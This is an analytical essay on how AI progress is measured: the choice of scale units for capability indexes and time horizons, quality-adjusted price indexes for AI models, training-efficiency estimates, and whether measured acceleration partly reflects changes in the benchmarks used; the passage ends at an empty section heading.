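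Lewis thinks the choice of curve affects details more than the broad trend. ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so a plot of ranks looks much like a plot of ECI. Yet rank is a bad unit for progress. A company could raise the top rank by a hundred places by releasing a hundred small upgrades, but by only one place if it released just the last. The close match mainly shows that models are spaced fairly evenly along ECI, and can't confirm that ECI's distances are right.

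Lewis objects that measuring ability in minutes of time horizon gives absurd results, even though minutes have a real zero and are all the same size, and so seem to escape the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If minutes measured ability, that gain of 426 minutes would make one update to one product larger than all earlier progress in AI, from the first computers to Opus 4.5. At 80% success, the gain would still be 40% as large as everything before it.

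The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, and at the bottom of its confidence interval the gain would be only about 25 minutes. But the objection doesn't depend on that model, because whenever a quantity more than doubles, the latest gain exceeds the entire previous total. This is strange only if the quantity is supposed to be ability, and not if it is something like money in a bank account.

Lewis suggests that human time grows exponentially with difficulty:

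ln(time taken) = difficulty of the task − ability of the person

A doctoral student in mathematics may need an hour for a problem that would take an adult without that training weeks of study, but few people would say the student is hundreds of times as able. If the equation is right, steady gains in AI ability would make horizons grow exponentially, and the logarithm of the horizon would be the better unit. Research on how long people take to answer test questions supports the general shape of this relationship, but it can't show that equal steps in the logarithm are equal steps in ability.

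### Tasks bunched at one level

Lizka Vaintrob (2026) makes a related argument in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*. Many benchmarks are mixed collections of tasks scored by the share completed, so the score rises fastest at the difficulty levels where the author happened to put the most tasks. Suppose ability rises by one level a year, and a test has 10 problems at the first level, 60 at the second and 30 at the third. The yearly scores will be 10%, 70% and 100%, so the second year looks like a breakthrough even though ability rose by the same amount every year.

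FrontierMath has 300 problems, so a 20-percentage-point gain means 60 more solved. Vaintrob notes that the model may have become much better at mathematics, or may have picked up one skill that 60 similar problems required. An analyst has to look at the problems to find out which happened, because the score alone can't distinguish the two.

Combining many benchmarks may not help much. If their authors favour the same subjects and levels of difficulty, the benchmarks' distortions will add up instead of cancelling out. Vaintrob's rough guess is that twenty benchmarks with the same trend might amount to only three independent pieces of evidence.

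Vaintrob is more comfortable than Lewis with time horizons and with experiments that measure how much faster people work with AI, because both use units that exist outside the test. The two positions are compatible, because minutes describe tasks well and Lewis objects only to using them to measure ability.

### The same problem with schoolchildren

Economists have studied this problem in reading tests. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, Bond and Lang (2012) asked whether the gap between black and white American children grows during the first years of school. Measuring whether a gap grows, like measuring acceleration, requires comparing distances on different parts of a scale.

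They start with an imaginary test that has four levels, taken by twenty black and twenty white children. Two children in each group are at the bottom level and two are at the top. Of the other sixteen in each group, fourteen black children are at the second level and two at the third, while two white children are at the second and fourteen at the third. The size of the gap depends on the values given to the levels, even when their order stays the same. If the levels count as 0, 1, 2 and 3, the gap is 0.73 standard deviations. If the second and third levels are worth almost the same, the gap almost vanishes. If only the step between those two levels counts, the gap is 1.20 standard deviations.

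Bond and Lang then looked for order-preserving scales that would make the gap grow as little or as much as possible in two real surveys. These are the gaps in standard deviations.

| Survey and scale | Kindergarten | Third grade |
|---|---|---|
| First survey, published scale | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| First survey, least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| First survey, most growth | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Second survey, published scale | 0.40 | about 0.75 |
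| Second survey, least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Second survey, most growth | 0.11 | 0.73 |

In the first survey, the gap more than doubled on the published scale and nearly disappeared on another. The extreme scales for that survey are implausible because they treat most scores as almost equal, with a few large jumps between them. In the second survey, Bond and Lang allowed only smooth rescaling, and the gap's growth still ranged from 0.05 to 0.62. The third-grade gap in that survey was substantial on all three scales, but how it had developed depended on the scale.

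### Units with a meaning of their own

A defender of log-odds can reply that a gain in log-odds has a definite meaning, because it gives the factor by which the odds of success have grown. Going from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds by 4, and going from 80% to 95% multiplies them by 4.75. Similarly, in chess ratings, a given lead in points implies the same odds of winning at every level. If all the questions in a test had the same slope, a given gain in ability would multiply the odds of success on every question by the same factor.

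An ECI point doesn't correspond to a fixed change in the odds of success, because the index's benchmarks have different slopes. A gain of 10 points multiplies the odds about eightfold on ARC-AGI and just over twofold on WeirdML. Even if the slopes were equal, the unit would still measure the ability to answer benchmark questions, which was Lewis's original complaint. That complaint doesn't matter to someone who wants to know how often a model will succeed at those tasks.

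Human time is also a meaningful unit. METR describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate, and employers buy labour by the hour. A METR researcher commenting on *How to game the METR plot* says that complex tasks are often made of several simpler ones, as buying groceries consists of driving to the shop, shopping and driving back. If each level of complexity combines several tasks from the level below, the time a task takes grows exponentially with its complexity.

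The same researcher doesn't expect a model with twice the horizon to be twice as useful. Its user steps in half as often, but each intervention takes longer because there is more work to check and the mistakes are more complicated. The researcher would not be surprised if a doubling made work on tasks much longer than the horizon only about 1.2 times as fast. If that held throughout, the roughly 200-fold growth in horizons from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 would make such work about four times as fast. The speedup would still grow exponentially, but it would take nearly four times as long to double as the horizon does.

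### Judging a unit by what it predicts

A unit can also be tied to an outcome that people care about. In *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang (2013) replaced each test score with the average number of years of schooling that children with that score eventually completed. A score of 11 might become 10.6 years, and a score of 12 might become 10.8. Before they corrected for measurement error, the gap between Black and white children grew quickly from kindergarten to seventh grade. After the correction, it was roughly constant, at about 0.7 years in reading and close to a full year in mathematics.

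This is the most promising answer to Lewis, because it turns a dispute about units into a question that data can settle. The answer could change with the outcome chosen, which for AI might be hours of work saved or what customers will pay. Lewis also considers economic measures the least bad option, but finds them only loosely linked to horizons so far. While horizons rose from about one hour to five, the effect of AI on software engineers in METR's studies went from a slowdown of about 20% to a speed-up of about 20%, though the later figure has many caveats.

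Other measures of AI are easier to predict from ECI than from a single benchmark. A straight-line fit between ECI and the logarithm of the horizon accounts for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that Ho and colleagues could test. This advantage may come from ECI's wide range of tests rather than from its unit.

Forecasters may not need units that represent equal amounts of ability. If a trend has been straight on some scale and stays straight, it will give good forecasts on that scale, even if the scale stretches ability unevenly. But trends sometimes bend, and a line fitted to capability scores up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated scores over the following year. A straight line also doesn't prove that its unit is the right one. A comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argues that if AI progress is linear,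 ECI is more likely to show it as linear than the logarithm of the horizon is. That may be so, but anyone who chooses a unit because it makes progress look steady can't then use it as evidence that progress is steady.

### What survives a change of unit

Many useful conclusions depend only on how models rank. The date when a model first matches an earlier one, or first passes a fixed threshold, is the same on every scale that ranks the models in the same order. So is one company's lag behind another, if an analyst measures it as the number of months the trailing company took to reach the leader's earlier level. A developer that has promised stronger safeguards once a model can complete a certain cyberattack needs to know only whether the model can complete it.

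If one company took twelve months to go from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's and another took eight, the second moved faster over that stretch in any unit. But this kind of comparison can't show whether the frontier is speeding up, because the frontier passes each level only once.

A claim about a single stated unit can also be checked without deciding whether that unit measures ability. One example is the claim that the doubling time of METR's time horizon, which is measured in minutes, fell from seven months to four. The claim becomes doubtful when someone drops the unit and shortens it to "AI progress nearly doubled in speed".

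The choice of unit can explain a gradual change of pace more easily than an abrupt one. If the slope of a trend doubles on a particular day, it doubles on that day in every unit with a smooth conversion, because the conversion rate between the units, f′(x), is the same just before and just after. A sharp break when reasoning models arrived would therefore show up in ECI points, log-odds and minutes, unless the scale itself changed abruptly at the same point. Lewis suspects that both ECI and time horizons change abruptly where harder tests take over from easier ones.

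## How fast is the cost of a given level of ability falling?

Published figures for how fast AI is getting cheaper range from 7% to 900-fold a year. All are in dollars, which avoids one problem with points and log-odds, since a dollar is the same size whichever model someone spends it on. The difficulty is holding ability constant while the models on sale keep changing.

### What happened with computers

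Statistical agencies often track prices with a matched-model index, which follows only products on sale in both periods compared. A new product affects the index only from its second period, when it has an earlier price to compare with. The index can still reflect quality improvements if sellers cut the prices of old products to compete with new ones. It misses most of the improvement if old products keep their prices and stop selling.

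Computers were the main test case. Until 1985 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) assumed that computer prices never changed. Economists at IBM then compared methods on mainframe processors sold between 1972 and 1984. A matched-model index fell by less than 9% a year, while hedonic indexes, which adjust for features such as speed and memory, fell by nearly a fifth a year. Over twelve years, a price would fall by about two-thirds at the slower rate and by more than nine-tenths at the faster one.

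BEA then adopted a hedonic index that it had developed with IBM. This raised measured growth because real output is spending divided by a price index. If spending on computers rises 10% in a year, real purchases rise 10% if prices stay the same, but 36% if prices fall 19%. Growth of this kind later dominated US GDP figures calculated at 1970 or 1980 prices.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) describes a similar problem with microprocessors. Chip makers stopped cutting the posted prices of existing chips when better ones came out, so the official matched-model index understated how fast chips were getting cheaper. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics still prices software in the consumer price index with matched models and no hedonic adjustment.

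### A regression that holds ability constant

A hedonic index comes from a regression of price on quality. For AI models it can take this form:

log p = α + βθ + δ

Here p is a model's price, θ is its ability, α is a constant and log is the natural logarithm. The premium for ability, β, comes mainly from comparing models on sale in the same month. Each month's δ measures how much cheaper or more expensive a model of a given ability is than in the first month.

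Suppose a model costs $10 in January. In February its price falls to $9.50, and a better model enters at $9. In the rest of the market, each extra unit of ability adds 0.7 to the log of the price, so a model that is one unit better usually costs about twice as much. If the new model is one unit better than the old one, a model of its ability would have cost about $20 in January. The price of that level of ability has therefore fallen by about 55%, from $20 to $9.

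| Measure | Fall from January to February |
|---|---|
| Matched-model index | 5% |
| Cheapest model at least as good as January's | 10% |
| Hedonic index, both February models counted equally | 35% |
| Hedonic comparison, new model only | 55% |

The 35% figure is an average, taken in logarithms, of the old model's small price cut and the new model's large one. If every customer switched to the new model at once, 55% would be a better measure of their gain. The correct weights depend on who buys each model, and public data on AI rarely show that.

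The premium β reflects how much more the market charges for extra ability, which may be a poor guide to how useful that ability is. If sellers charged the same for good and bad models, β would be zero and the regression would not count improvements in ability.

### A price index for AI models

Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, mostly from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's web pages. The prices are per token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word on average. Each is a weighted average in which the price of text the customer sends counts three times as much as the price of text the model produces. Zhu also fitted a scale of ability to 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 models. The index uses about 500 models that have both a price and an ability estimate.

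From January 2025 to July 2026, matched-model indexes fell by about 7% a year (0.07 in logarithms). Zhu's main hedonic index fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in logarithms), with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 59%. By that estimate, the matched-model method missed 86% of the decline in logarithms.

The regression makes it possible to see where the decline came from. Its errors average zero in every month, so each change in the index splits exactly into two parts:

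change in δ = change in average log price − β × change in average ability

In Zhu's yearly figures, the cost of a given level of ability changed by −0.51. The average posted price rose slightly (+0.07), so the whole decline came from companies selling better models at similar prices (−0.58).

Almost all of the index's decline happened in a few months. February and September 2025 account for half of it. In each of the three largest monthly drops, models already on sale moved the index by no more than 0.2%. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, account for nearly two-thirds of the September drop. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, accounts for about a third of February's. Starting the series one month later, after the February drop, lowers the yearly rate from 0.51 to 0.43.

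The index didn't fall from January to July 2026, possibly because the premium for ability had shrunk. When Zhu treats the ability estimates as exact, a model one standard deviation better costs about 3.5 times as much in the first thirteen months of data and 1.9 times as much in the last thirteen. The same improvement in ability therefore lowers the index about half as much at the end of the data as at the start.

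### The same ranking with a different rate

The index depends on estimates of ability, which are uncertain, especially for models that few people have tested. Zhu handled this uncertainty in three ways.

The main method, which Zhu registered before doing the analysis, replaces each model's ability with 20 random draws from the range its scores allow. The draws take no account of prices, so they weaken the link between price and ability and make the index fall more slowly. A simpler method treats the best estimates as exact. The remaining method, regression calibration, pulls uncertain estimates towards the average for models that entered in the same month:

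adjusted ability = m + λ(θ − m), where λ = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Here m is that average, τ² is the variance of true ability around it and s is the standard error of the model's estimate. With Zhu's τ² of 0.275, an estimate keeps 94% of its distance from the average if its standard error is 0.135, a typical value, but only 22% if its standard error is 1.

Zhu then audited the ability scale, which depends on ten anchor benchmarks used to test both older and newer models. For each anchor, Zhu checked whether models of equal overall ability but from different years scored differently. They did on six of the nine anchors with enough data: MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Either contamination or newer models' extra practice with the question format would produce this pattern.

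Refitting the scale without the six suspect anchors barely changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998), but it changed the measured price decline much more.

| How the index treats error in ability | All ten anchors | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 0.51 a year (40%) | 0.34 a year (29%) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 a year (53%) | 0.35 a year (30%) |
| Estimates treated as exact | 0.89 a year (59%) | 0.38 a year (32%) |

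The rate falls by 0.40 with regression calibration and by 0.51 with estimates treated as exact, both statistically significant declines. With random draws it falls by 0.17, which could be chance. Without the six anchors, only the last method gives a decline clearly different from zero.

The measured fall in price depends on how far apart a yardstick places models, even when their ranking stays the same. Suppose one model costs $5 and another, one unit better, costs $10, so each extra unit of ability doubles the price. A third model then enters at $10. If it is one unit better than the second, the price of a given level of ability has halved. If it is only 0.3 units better, the price has fallen 19%.

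In Zhu's data, the six anchors mainly affect how much price rises with ability. With estimates treated as exact, the average model on sale improves by about 1.5 standard deviations over the period whether or not the scale includes the anchors. But leaving them out lowers the premium for one standard deviation of ability from 1.00 to 0.48 in log price, so the same improvement adds about half as much to log price.

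This is direct evidence for the concern about units in the previous section. One scale gives more than twice the rate of the other, even though their rankings have a correlation of 0.998. A high correlation between ECI and another index is therefore weak support for a claim about the speed of progress.

The result doesn't show that contamination caused the difference, because removing the suspect anchors changed the mix of subjects as well as the quality of the data. Five of the six suspect anchors test knowledge or common sense. The four that remain are two mathematics tests, WeirdML and METR's time horizons, which lean heavily towards programming. The preferred contamination test compares models released before and after a benchmark, but Zhu couldn't run it on seven of the ten anchors because almost no model in the data is older than they are.

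### A false fall in August, and the price of a finished task

The first version of Zhu's paper reported a faster decline of 0.73 a year because its data ran to August 2026. The August prices came from live web pages, which listed models differently from the archived pages, so 286 of July's 295 listings disappeared and 233 of August's 242 were new. Yet the median price change was zero among the 203 models with prices in both months.

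August alone had lowered the index by about a third. Zhu's November revision ends in July instead. Zhu chose this endpoint after seeing the August result, overruling a rule set in advance, but the paper reports both rates so that readers can judge. As with METR's change of software, switching data sources at one point in the series had created what looked like a real change.

Prices per token can also mislead because models use different numbers of tokens. If a new reasoning model costs half as much per token as an older model but uses four times as many tokens, the customer pays twice as much for the answer. Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task by multiplying each model's price per token by the number of tokens it uses on a standard set of tests.

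The results are inconclusive. One version of the index rises by 0.31 a year, another rises by 0.79 and a third falls by 0.48, and none of these is clearly different from zero. The three versions cover different months, and Zhu had to apply token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 to all earlier months. The first version of the paper reported a result for completed tasks, which the revision withdraws.

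### Following the cheapest model

Many researchers track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a set benchmark score. This method doesn't use an ability scale, so stretching the scale doesn't affect the result.

Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI applied this method to six benchmarks in 2025. These are the successive record-low prices for matching GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond.

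| Date | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

Epoch AI fits a straight line to the logarithms of these prices and gets a fall of 40-fold a year. Comparing just the first and last prices gives about 27-fold a year. The fitted line is steeper because it starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's. It also doesn't show that the price hardly moved after May 2024.

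Across all benchmarks and thresholds, the rates of price decline range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The 900-fold figure comes from four models, released within seven months, that reached a threshold of 53% on GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o's score. Phi 4, the last and cheapest of the four, only just reached it. Epoch AI found that two testers' scores for the same model on this benchmark differ by 2.9 points on average. If Phi 4 had scored one point lower, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash would have replaced it, and the same method would have given a rate of about 150-fold.

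The threshold method can also exaggerate how fast the price falls, because it adds a data point only when a cheaper model appears. If none appears for a year, the fitted line doesn't change.

The cheapest model to reach a given score also tends to be one that does better on that benchmark than its general ability would suggest. Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, holds the final price record in 9 of Epoch AI's 21 trends, and Zhang and colleagues found that earlier Phi models scored lower on new problems like those in GSM8K than on GSM8K itself. But this is unlikely to be the main reason for the high rates. In Epoch AI's data, Phi 4 holds no record on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and the price of matching GPT-4 there still fell more than 70-fold a year.

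### The cost of running the whole test

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, counted tokens as well as their price. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the cheapest price then available, for April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × log-odds(score) + β₂ × time

This is a hedonic regression that uses one benchmark score to measure quality and a steady trend instead of separate month effects. The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score. The table gives the yearly fall in cost, with 90% confidence intervals for those models.

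| Benchmark | Models not beaten on both | All models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 3.8-fold |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32.2) | 1.6-fold |

The interval for SWE-bench Verified is wide enough to include no fall at all.

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are much lower than Epoch AI's. They count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, they have far more models for each benchmark, and their data leave out the earliest years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. The last reason is doubtful, because Epoch AI's median rate rose from 50-fold to 200-fold when it removed its data from before January 2024. The extra tokens may also explain less of the gap than they seem to, since Epoch AI found broadly similar declines when it used the total cost of running a test.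 However, Epoch AI left out reasoning models, which use the most tokens.

The rate also depends heavily on the level of ability. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest range.

At the same time, the cost of running the best model available rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because each new record needed much more computation than the last. Among the models not beaten on both cost and score, log-odds on GPQA Diamond rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 at constant cost. About half of the measured progress was therefore associated with higher spending per question. On OTIS Mock AIME, holding cost constant reduced the yearly gain only from 2.6 to 2.2.

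Falling prices have several causes, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate them. They assumed that openly available models, which any company can host, sell at close to cost. If so, the faster fall for all models together reflects shrinking profit margins. On GPQA Diamond this gives

5.3 = 1.15 (competition) × 1.43 (cheaper hardware) × 3.2 (better algorithms)

On OTIS Mock AIME, competition accounts for a factor of 2.5 and algorithms for 3.3. The algorithms factor is what remains after removing the other two factors, so it also includes the effects of any subsidies or errors in the rest of the calculation.

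### Paying for a correct answer

A cheap model that is usually wrong may cost more per correct answer than an expensive one. In *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), Mehmet Hamza Erol and colleagues therefore proposed measuring the expected cost of one correct solution, which they call cost-of-pass. If an attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds half the time, a correct solution costs 20 cents on average, assuming the user can recognise it.

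The cost-of-pass calculation also includes human experts among the available options. If no model can do a task, the price is the expert's fee. This gives new abilities the starting price that is missing in the new-goods problem. For difficult mathematical tasks, the lowest cost-of-pass roughly halved every few months. Gundlach and colleagues cite yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

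*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, with Luke Emberson, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, gives the broadest estimate. It tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess, when the analyst can choose the model, how long it reasons and how many tokens it may use. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

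The cost can fall much faster in individual cases. In one example, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to $0.0004 in mid-2026. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) calls this a 725-fold decline in under 18 months. That is about 80-fold a year, far above the report's average. The example names the earlier model as o3 but dates it 31 January, when OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini.

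Roodman and Bye (2026) say in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of AI is falling six times faster than the price of computing and 54 times faster than the price of electricity did in the century to 1973. These ratios presumably compare logarithms of the price changes, because a 13-fold annual fall divided by 54 would be a price rise. On that reading, computing gets about 35% cheaper a year and electricity got about 5% cheaper.

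### Why the rates are so far apart

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has also built a quality-adjusted price index, which covers text and other kinds of AI, weighted by an assumed pattern of demand. Zhu reports that the index fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, which is equivalent to 58% a year, or 0.88 a year in natural logarithms. The table gives all the main estimates in the same unit.

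| Estimate | Period | What it prices | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | January 2025 to July 2026 | Tokens, same model | 1.07-fold |
| Zhu, hedonic | January 2025 to July 2026 | Tokens, average model | 1.4- to 2.4-fold |
| OECD | March 2023 to January 2025 | Several kinds of AI | 2.4-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Running a benchmark | 5- to 10-fold |
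| Roodman | Since 2023 | Cheapest way to reach a score | 13-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2025 analysis | Up to early 2025 | Tokens, cheapest model | 9- to 900-fold |

Part of the gap comes from tracking the lowest price instead of the average. Suppose five equally able models cost $10 each and a sixth enters at $1. The lowest price falls 90%, while the geometric average falls 32%. The 90% figure is closer to what customers save if they all switch to the new model, and the 32% figure is closer if few of them do.

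Some evidence suggests that customers do switch. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, Zhu's hedonic method gives a 7-fold annual fall when all models are weighted equally and a 21-fold fall when they are weighted by tokens used. Those rates are close to the threshold estimates, though the sample is small and comes from a single marketplace.

However, following the cheapest model doesn't close the gap in Zhu's full data. The lowest price fell only 1.6-fold a year among models above the January 2025 median ability, and 2.3-fold among those above the lower limit of the top quarter. Both levels were well below the frontier, where Gundlach and colleagues found the fastest declines.

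Measured costs usually fall fastest when the threshold is a score that a frontier model has just reached. The first model to reach it is often large and expensive, and nobody has yet tried to do so cheaply. Soviet statisticians had a similar problem when they priced new machines at their early cost of production. A 13-fold yearly fall may be accurate for the first years after a score becomes possible but far too fast for ordinary uses that models mastered long ago.

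Nobody has calculated all these measures on the same models, dates and tasks, so we can't say exactly how much each choice affects the measured rate. Zhu's figures for completed tasks include only 14 of the 87 models that set record-low costs in the data behind Roodman's report, too few to check the 13-fold estimate. A useful comparison would need monthly records of each model's price and how many tokens it uses at each setting.

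### Training computation at constant ability

Researchers also measure how much less computation it takes to train a model of a given ability as methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated this from the ability scale behind ECI, using the equation

C = k × ln F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, k is the gain in capability from more computation, and b represents the quality of the training method. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same capability with exp(Δb ÷ k) times less computation.

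To estimate k, the researchers needed models that differ in size but share a training method. They had enough data for three families from Meta, with four models in each.

| Reference family | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in computation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

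The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The average k across the families is about 6-fold. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

The choice of reference family determines how much progress the analyst credits to larger training runs. Suppose frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year while training computation quadruples. With k at 0.20, the extra computation accounts for about half of the rise, and the rest implies a 4-fold gain in efficiency. With k at 0.12, the extra computation accounts for less than a third, and the implied efficiency gain is about 24-fold.

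The calculation also depends on distances along the ability scale, and because it is exponential, a modest error in those distances produces a large error in the rate. With the average k of 0.168 and the same growth in capability and computation, the implied efficiency gain is 6.6-fold a year. If the scale exaggerates recent gains by 20% relative to the differences among the LLaMA models, the true gain is only 3.8-fold.

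The equation assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computation for small and large models. Gundlach and others tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier work had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but small-scale experiments and published results for individual improvements accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold.

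Much of the unexplained gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of neural network, with transformers, the type behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation. Once they included this effect, the researchers could account for a gain of about 6,900-fold at the frontier, but progress for small models had been far slower.

The measured gain from a new algorithm can depend on scale. Suppose an old algorithm needs F operations to reach some level of ability and a new one needs F to the power 0.8. The new algorithm needs 100 times fewer operations when F is 10¹⁰ and 10,000 times fewer when F is 10²⁰. A company that kept using the new algorithm and only trained larger models would seem to become more efficient every year, as long as analysts kept comparing it with the old one.

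## How much of the reported acceleration could come from the measure?

Most claims that AI progress has sped up concern one of two periods. Several measures start rising faster in 2024, and in November 2026 METR concluded that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025. In both cases, changes in the tests could explain part of the acceleration, though probably not all of it.

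### The break in 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace by fitting a line that can bend once to frontier models' capability scores. They estimated both the date of the bend and the slope on either side, and counted an acceleration as detected if the later slope was at least twice the earlier one. On the real data, the bend came in April 2024, and the slope increased from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a 1.95-fold increase that was just short of their threshold.

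Growth in time horizons may have sped up by a similar amount. Kwa and colleagues found that the doubling time might have fallen from seven months to four in 2024, which would make growth 1.75 times as fast.

Ho and colleagues tested the method on simulated scores. When they built in a twofold acceleration and moderate noise, the method detected the acceleration within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of trials, on average, when they had built in none. This false-positive rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of time the data covered.

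Suppose someone gives an acceleration a 50% chance beforehand and assumes that the method never misses a real one. A positive result would raise that probability to 72% if the method's false-alarm rate is 38%, to 88% if the rate is 14%, and to 65% if it is 54%. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend it as a prompt for further investigation.

Finding the same change in time horizons is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than finding it in an independent measure, because ECI and time horizons cover many of the same models, use nearly the same equation and lean towards similar skills. If the two were independent and each gave false alarms 38% of the time, both would do so only 14% of the time. The simulations also deal with random noise, whereas a change in the kind of benchmark people write would shift many scores in the same direction.

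### A bend or a jump?

Reasoning models, the usual explanation for the acceleration, could still have caused it even though the estimated bend comes about five months before OpenAI released the first ones. If scores jump, a fitted line that can bend but not jump has to start rising before they do. The original capability scores of four models suggest that this may have happened.

| Step | Time between releases | Gain in capability | Gain per year |
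|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 months | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini | 3 months | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| o1-mini to GPT-5 | 11 months | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Capability grew by far the fastest in the step that ends with a reasoning model. After that step, it grew at 0.54 units a year, about 1.5 times the slope that Ho and colleagues estimate for the years before April 2024. A one-off jump followed by a 1.5-fold increase in pace would therefore fit these scores about as well as a doubling of the pace.

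The size of the jump is uncertain. On the current ECI scale, o1-mini is between 3 and 8 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A 3-point gap is no more than three months of progress at the later rate of 14 points a year.

### Lewis's explanation

Lewis offers a rival explanation for the reported acceleration in 2024. Many new benchmarks came out at about the time companies began training models to reason, and most of them tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. The new models were strongest in these skills, so the change in tests could have made steady progress look as if it were speeding up, or made a modest acceleration look large.

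Lewis's main evidence is that benchmarks released from 2024 on have slopes that are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, so the same gain in ability moves their scores further. The ECI calculation estimates each benchmark's slope and adjusts for it, so steeper slopes don't automatically inflate ECI. But the adjustment works only if the estimated slopes are right and every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape.

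The original method includes a penalty that pulls slopes towards zero. Lewis finds that without this penalty, the newer benchmarks are about twice as steep as the older ones. If the true ratio is 2 but the calculation uses 1.5, it overstates the gaps between newer models by a third relative to those between older models. Steady progress would then look like a 1.33-fold acceleration. Correcting for this would reduce the measured acceleration from 1.95-fold to about 1.5-fold.

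A change in which skills the tests emphasize could have a larger effect. Suppose models' recall of facts improves by a steady 0.3 units a year and their reasoning by a steady 0.7. If the tests first give recall 80% of the weight and later give reasoning 80%, the index's growth rises from 0.38 to 0.62 units a year, a 1.6-fold acceleration, even though neither skill is improving any faster.

With the same weights, the new tests could account for the whole 1.95-fold change only if reasoning had improved 3.3 times as fast as recall, even before 2024. This seems unlikely, because companies had not yet begun the large-scale training that later made reasoning improve so quickly. If reasoning began to improve faster in 2024, part of the acceleration was real and the new tests made it look larger than it was.

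### The join in METR's tasks

Lewis suspects a similar problem with time horizons. About a quarter of METR's tasks are single steps that take a person less than a minute, and most of the rest are longer HCAST tasks. The share of tasks that the best models complete starts to rise faster once it passes about 25%, roughly the point where the tasks switch from short to long.

Long tasks may separate models more sharply than short ones because they consist of many steps. If a model's chance of getting one step right rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on one-step tasks rises by 5 percentage points. On tasks with ten independent steps, its success rate rises from 35% to 60%. Measured in log-odds, the gain is still about 1.4 times as large on the ten-step tasks. METR's curve has one slope for all of a model's tasks, so it can't exactly fit both the one-step and the ten-step tasks.

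This would also explain why Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon fell when METR counted every short task as a pass, because the curve could then follow the steeper pattern of the long tasks.

The join seems to account for only a minor part of the acceleration. If it had caused the whole change in 2024, progress on the long tasks alone should have looked fast before 2024 as well. Lewis notes that the trend is indeed steeper without the short tasks, but the recent rate that Kwa and colleagues got without them was within 11% of their long-run rate, a small difference compared with a 1.75-fold acceleration.

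Another irregularity in METR's tasks could have temporarily sped up measured growth. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so horizons should grow unusually fast while the best models pass through that range. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of the range in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was well above it by February 2025. If this were the only cause of the acceleration, growth should then have slowed. Instead, horizons rose from about one hour to 12 hours in the following year, a doubling time of 3.3 months.

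### Tests that should tell the explanations apart

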